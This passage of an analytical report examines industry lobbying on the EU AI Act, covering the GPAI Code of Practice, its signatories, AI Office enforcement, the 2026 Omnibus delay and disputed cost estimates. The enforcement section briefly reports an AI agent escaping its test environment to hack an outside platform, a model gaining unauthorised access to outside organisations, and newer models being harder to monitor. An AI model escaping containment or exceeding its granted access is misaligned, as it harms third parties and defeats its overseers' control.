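Under the third draft, providers that bought or downloaded datasets were to make reasonable efforts to find out how the data had been collected. The final text dropped this provision. It requires signatories to respect paywalls, keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites, guard against output that infringes copyright and accept complaints. These measures fit fairly easily within a policy for obeying copyright law.

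De Champris said that the chapter "has worsened" and listed requirements for search engines among its new measures. But the search measure was not new, as the Central and Eastern European associations had objected in April to a passage saying that an opt-out from AI training should not make a website harder to find in search results. They were right that Article 53 does not deal with search results, but the final text only encourages search engines to make sure that opting out does not have this effect.

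Rightsholders thought the drafts too lenient. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, said in its statement *From Bad to Worse* (2025) that the third draft "overwhelmingly favours AI developers".

The April letter called the draft's reporting obligations "heavy and complicated", and the longer paper objected that requests for additional information had no clear legal basis. The final text partly met this complaint. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, authorities receive the documentation meant for them only on request and must state the legal basis. Open-source models need no such documentation unless they carry systemic risk. But signatories whose models carry systemic risk must also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents but does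 not mention these routine filings.

The associations were partly right that the Code goes beyond the Act. Its provisions on external evaluation and filings go further than the articles clearly require, but its list of risks and most of its copyright chapter do not. The Code may also fall short of the Act on one point. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into whether the Code lets some providers avoid documenting energy consumption that the Act requires them to record, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

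A voluntary code can lawfully go beyond what the law requires as long as companies are free to refuse it, but in practice they may have less freedom to do so. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, infers from the AI Office's first formal requests that it expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, the Code is now the standard for all providers, and the associations were right to worry about its scope, even where they misread the Act.

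### Who had the drafters' ear

At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the Code's drafting. It is based on interviews with participants, several of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers that Google, Microsoft and BusinessEurope had sent to national governments.

The two groups found that model providers had attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, and European developers such as Mistral. About 350 other organisations had to rely on large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted on other people's questions and could not unmute themselves. Participants said they never received the minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third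 draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of the third draft, which promised dedicated workshops to model providers and to member states. There was a case for holding the workshops, since the providers know what is technically feasible and the Code only works if they sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

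The best evidence that companies influenced the Code is its treatment of discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for assessing the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The copyright chapter was also weakened, with "due diligence" on outside datasets replaced by "reasonable efforts". The companies got much of what they wanted, but there was other pressure for such changes. The Commission had made simplification a priority, and in February the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

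The investigation contains much less about the trade associations. Its documents come from individual companies, apart from BusinessEurope's paper. These companies had direct access to the chairs and needed a representative less than they had during the negotiations on the Act.

In May the two campaign groups complained to the Ombudsman about the consultants who had helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups argued two of the contractors, Wavestone and Intellera, had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The consultants mostly organised meetings, but participants said they also summarised written comments for the drafters, a task where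 bias would be hard to detect. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

The complaint seems to have had no result. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing inquiries on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One was the inquiry into energy data, and none concerned the consultants, so she had either closed the case by then or never opened an inquiry.

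Access became an issue again in the final weeks of drafting. In an opinion piece of 30 June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access at that stage. After the Code was published, five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, protested that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened risk assessment and mitigation. They also said that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted. Benifei nevertheless urged companies to sign, saying that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for staying out.

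### Who signed

Most of the large developers signed the code. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. An April version of the list had 28 names, but the eight that no longer appeared in September were little-known organisations.

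Meta refused to sign the Code and announced its decision shortly after publication. Its chief lobbyist had said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes. Apple is also missing from the list of signatories.

CCIA's members therefore split. Amazon and Google signed the code, which CCIA said would put signatories at a disadvantage, while Meta and Apple did not. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google repeated CCIA's concerns about copyright and trade secrets but acknowledged that the final version was closer to what it wanted than the first. Microsoft's decision to sign fits BSA's milder verdict better than CCIA's.

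CCIA warned in December 2024 that companies might not sign the code, which for most of them turned out to be a bargaining position. It was effective because a code without signatories would have embarrassed the Commission. The signatures suggest that the final burden was bearable for most of the companies CCIA spoke for. The criticism may still have been sincere, since a company can dislike a text but prefer signing it to proving compliance on its own.

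### Enforcement since August 2026

The GPAI duties began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks, impose fines and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

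The first formal requests went out on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers of the most advanced models protect them from theft and monitor their use, and how much access they give to external evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). External evaluation, which the associations had fought in every draft, was among the first things the AI Office checked. Questions about copyright also went to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal requests.

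That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents made the questions more urgent. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Sixteen months earlier, the Central and Eastern European associations had dismissed loss of control as theoretical.

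Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less certain whether the Act covers these incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes during testing.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also reports an open letter in which three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers. The signatories pointed out that the strictest duties still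 depend largely on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

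## The campaign to delay the Act, 2025 to 2026

The associations began to complain about the rest of the timetable while the experts were still drafting the Code. On 17 January 2025, eight digital lobbies told the Commission that the Act came with "significantly short deadlines", according to Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*. By the summer, the associations were calling to "stop the clock" by postponing the duties that did not yet apply.

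### The argument about standards

The associations had their best case on the high-risk rules. These were due to apply to systems in the listed areas from August 2026, but the harmonised standards for them were late. The standards were officially due by August 2025. In June of that year, DigitalEurope reported that the committee writing them expected the first in mid-2026 and the full set no earlier than December 2026. CEN's quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, took longer still. The committee sent out the draft for comment at the end of October 2025, and the standard's catalogue entry gives a forecast publication date of 31 January 2027, six months after the rules were supposed to start.

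Companies also need time to comply after a standard is published. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI. Most thought the August 2026 deadline impractical and estimated that complying with a single standard takes about 12 months, even with outside help. Some established companies, especially those used to medical device rules, were more confident.

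A company can legally comply without a standard, but it must then convince the authorities by other means, and many member states had not yet chosen those authorities. Only eight had clearly designated them, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*. The alliance had opposed the larger associations over GPAI models, which makes its support for a delay somewhat more persuasive.

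Critics replied that a delay leaves people unprotected for longer. If recruitment software rejects someone unfairly in early 2027, discrimination law still applies, but the software's maker has no duty under the Act to check its training data or make human oversight possible. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said the Commission was putting fundamental rights at risk in favour of Big Tech, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, found a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

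Tying the delay to standards can also reward slow standard-setting, because companies and their associations help write the standards and get another month without duties for each month the committee runs late. There are innocent reasons for the lateness, since the committee could not start in earnest until the Act was final and had to write many standards from scratch. But Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" when standards are late. DigitalEurope and Bitkom both asked lawmakers to delete that power, arguing that it discourages companies from investing in the standards process. That request weakens their case for delay, because the specifications could have given companies much of the certainty they said they lacked.

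### What industry asked for in 2025

In May, Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen*, a short paper on the standards, asked for at least 24 more months for all high-risk systems. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* repeated the request in June and also called for delaying fines by the same period and postponing the transparency duties in Article 50, which include marking AI-generated content. Bitkom justified the 24 months by noting that one standard often takes more than a year to implement and that about 35 were on the way. Companies would work on many of these at once, so the total time needed is shorter than those figures suggest.

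DigitalEurope's paper of 4 June proposed that each requirement apply automatically 12 months after its standard was published. This addresses the problem of late standards more directly than Bitkom's fixed extension, but it sets no final date, so a requirement would never apply if its standard were never published.

Bitkom wanted extra time on the GPAI rules only for companies that signed the Code, and DigitalEurope wanted to exempt models already on the market, but neither asked for a general delay. CCIA Europe went further on 26 June, when it asked EU leaders meeting in Brussels for "a bold 'stop-the-clock' intervention". It explicitly included the GPAI rules due on 2 August but did not say how long the pause should last.

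A week later, nearly 50 chief executives of European companies published an open letter calling for a two-year pause on both the GPAI and the high-risk rules, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports. Airbus and Mistral were among the companies. The executives wrote on behalf of their companies rather than a trade association, but their request was much the same as CCIA Europe's.

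The case for delaying the GPAI rules was weaker. These rules did not depend on harmonised standards, and the Code, the document that had been missing, came out about three weeks before the deadline. The AI Office also could not enforce the rules until a year after the deadline.

### From refusal to proposal

Some governments were sympathetic. Poland suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years. But on 4 July the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "there is no grace period, there is no pause". The IAPP reports that another spokesperson kept "all options" open for a digital simplification package planned for later that year. The GPAI duties took effect on schedule in August.

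On 19 November 2025, less than five months after Regnier's refusal, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Under its AI Omnibus, the rules would apply by December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and by August 2028 to those in regulated products. The Commission could bring the rules in sooner, within six months, if it found that adequate standards and other support were available.

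DigitalEurope (2025) welcomed the proposal as "the right direction of travel". By February it was asking for fixed dates because companies need about a year to adapt to a standard and could not plan around a decision the Commission had not yet made.

### Different priorities in 2026

With a delay likely, the associations turned to what else the Omnibus should change. DigitalEurope's main concern was Annex I, which lists the product laws that interact with the Act. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, such as machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, alongside their existing safety rules. The Commission must write AI requirements into a product's own law before they apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper of 16 February,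 asked lawmakers to move the rest of Section A too, starting with machinery.

The practical argument for this is that a manufacturer would otherwise have to satisfy two sets of rules for one product, and too few inspection bodies could check both. In June 2025, DigitalEurope cited an estimate that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act. The drawback is that products in Section B have no AI requirements until the Commission writes them.

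DigitalEurope feared that lawmakers would accept a weak reform to secure the delay before August. It therefore wanted them to adopt the delay as a separate law and spend longer on the rest of the reform. In DigitalEurope's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl warned that rushing "will freeze unresolved problems for years". The EU had done something similar with its sustainability reporting rules in 2025, when the Parliament approved a separate delay within about five weeks of the Commission's proposal.

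On 12 March, nearly 50 associations made the same request in DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). The signatories included Bitkom and associations of carmakers, engineering firms and medical technology companies.

CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, AmCham EU, ITI, BSA and ten other groups published their own letter on 10 April. The letter, *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (BSA, 2026), called for a swift agreement and supported the Parliament's plan to move all of Section A, but most of its specific requests concerned labelling. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, and the Commission had offered a six-month grace period for systems already on the market. The signatories wanted 12 months for both existing and new systems, and the same grace period for deployers' labelling duties under Article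 50(4).

The two camps agreed on most points but differed in emphasis. DigitalEurope's February paper had also asked for a 12-month grace period on the transparency duties, but the March letter did not. Only the carmakers' association, ACEA, signed both letters. DigitalEurope's camp included many makers of physical products, while CCIA Europe and DOT Europe represent companies whose products generate or publish AI content.

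### The deal of 7 May 2026

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 7 May.

| Demand | Who pressed for it in 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed later dates for the high-risk rules | Both camps | Met: 2 December 2027 for listed areas, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| A separate law for the delay | DigitalEurope, Bitkom | Refused |
| Machinery moved to sectoral law | DigitalEurope and Bitkom, backed by CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, AmCham EU, ITI and BSA | Met |
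| Medical devices moved to sectoral law | The same groups | Refused, but the Commission can switch off overlapping requirements |
| 12 months' grace on labelling AI output | CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, AmCham EU, ITI, BSA; also DigitalEurope | Refused: providers of existing systems have until 2 December 2026 |
| No registration for systems in listed areas that providers consider not high-risk | CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, AmCham EU, ITI, BSA; also DigitalEurope | Refused |

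The delay is 16 months for the listed areas and 12 months for regulated products, shorter than the 24 months Bitkom had wanted. If the quality management standard appears in January 2027 as forecast, companies in the listed areas will have ten months to adopt it, close to the year DigitalEurope had asked for.

Machinery is not fully exempt from AI rules. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, according to Agence Europe. Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had also called for machinery to be excluded, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Siemens has a seat on DigitalEurope's board, so the company's influence is hard to distinguish from the association's.

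In DigitalEurope's press release on the deal, *AI omnibus* (2026), Bonefeld-Dahl announced "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", a reference to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but regretted that lawmakers had "dropped the ball" for medical technology. CCIA Europe was much less pleased. Its *AI Omnibus* called the delay "the bare minimum", and Boniface de Champris found it "disappointing to see so much effort and political grandstanding yield so few results". These reactions are consistent with the table, which shows that DigitalEurope's manufacturers won on machinery while CCIA Europe's members lost on labelling.

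The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Without the amendment, the first high-risk rules would have applied six days later.

### Three cost figures and their sources

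DigitalEurope backed its case with estimates of what the Act would cost. Three of them recur in its texts, and for each one DigitalEurope left out conditions stated in the original source.

DigitalEurope used the oldest cost figure in November 2023, when it wrote that putting one AI product on the market could cost a firm of 50 employees "well over €300,000", according to "the Commission's own data". The joint letter of March 2026 gave the figure as €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. A day later, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) rounded it to €320,000 and applied it to a firm of 50 workers making AI tools for sectors such as machinery or medical devices.

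DigitalEurope's figure probably comes from a study that the Commission ordered from outside researchers, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The think tank CEPS, which led the study, explained its numbers in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Setting up an entirely new quality management system, meaning a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,400 a year. DigitalEurope's figure is near the top of the set-up range.

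A firm pays the full amount only if it has no quality management system, and it pays less for its next AI product. Many of the manufacturers in Bonefeld-Dahl's example already have such a system. Bitkom itself pointed out that 1.25 million sites worldwide are certified to ISO 9001, the general standard for these systems. In 2021 a Commission official told Tech Monitor that a similar estimate of up to €400,000 referred to a company of 100 employees and described a "truly exceptional case".

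Established manufacturers would still have to add procedures specific to AI, so they would still have some costs. The Commission's numbers also have academic critics. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* is mostly an explanation and critique of them.

The second figure, €600,000, comes from the interviews by Kilian and colleagues, but their section on costs does not contain this total. Bonefeld-Dahl's reference list shows that she added €300,000 in annual operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The €300,000 is the top of a range reported by legal technology firms, the €200,000 is one medical technology company's estimate, and the €100,000 is what AI providers expected to pay each year for compliance staff. The total mixes annual and one-off costs, and it may count staff twice because the legal technology firms' figure could already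 include them.

By May 2026 DigitalEurope was claiming that moving machinery to Section B would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in "duplicative" costs in the first year. The interviews do not support this. The companies interviewed were estimating the cost of complying with the AI Act, not just the part of that cost that duplicates machinery law, and none of the three amounts came from a machinery maker.

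Kilian and colleagues also wrote that such costs "might seem reasonable" for providers of high-risk systems, but they worried more about the costs for companies that would follow the rules voluntarily. Robert Kilian has ties to industry himself, as he sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems.

DigitalEurope cited the third figure, a fall of nearly 20% in AI investment, in its press release on the May deal. The figure comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), a paper for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank. Mueller also forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

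CEPS objected that Mueller had misused its research. Its study estimated that compliance would raise the cost of a high-risk AI system by up to 17%, and Mueller had apparently applied this to all AI investment. CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Mueller answered that the 10% was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the economy was exposed. Even that share would give only about €11 billion. CEPS also pointed out that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, not the whole sector.

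CEPS did not separately assess the forecast 20% fall in investment, but that forecast is much weaker if it rests on the same costs. It also covered only the years to 2025, before the high-risk rules began to apply, so it was a poor guide to their effects by the time DigitalEurope cited it. The €31 billion in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article is a five-year total, equal to about €6.2 billion a year, which is nearly twice DigitalEurope's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year further down in the article.

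Her article gives more persuasive evidence, the case of a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals triggered its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. This is a single case and the company is unnamed, but it shows how the rules could deter a useful product, and it doesn't depend on an estimate for the whole economy.

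### Bitkom and national enforcement

The Omnibus left most enforcement of the high-risk rules to national authorities. In Germany, the implementing law, known as KI-MIG, determines which authorities do this. Bitkom had warned in its June 2025 paper that authorities in different countries might interpret the same rule differently. It wanted them to recognise each other's interpretations and to give companies time to correct honest mistakes before imposing penalties. It also wanted Article 82 deleted, which lets a national authority demand further measures when a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

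DigitalEurope preferred to give the AI Office more power and make it independent of the Commission. The Omnibus goes a little way in this direction by having the AI Office supervise AI systems built on a GPAI model if the same company provides both, except in fields such as law enforcement, border management and finance. A German firm that builds recruitment software on another company's model will continue to answer to a national authority, so Bitkom's concern about differing interpretations still applies to many of its members.
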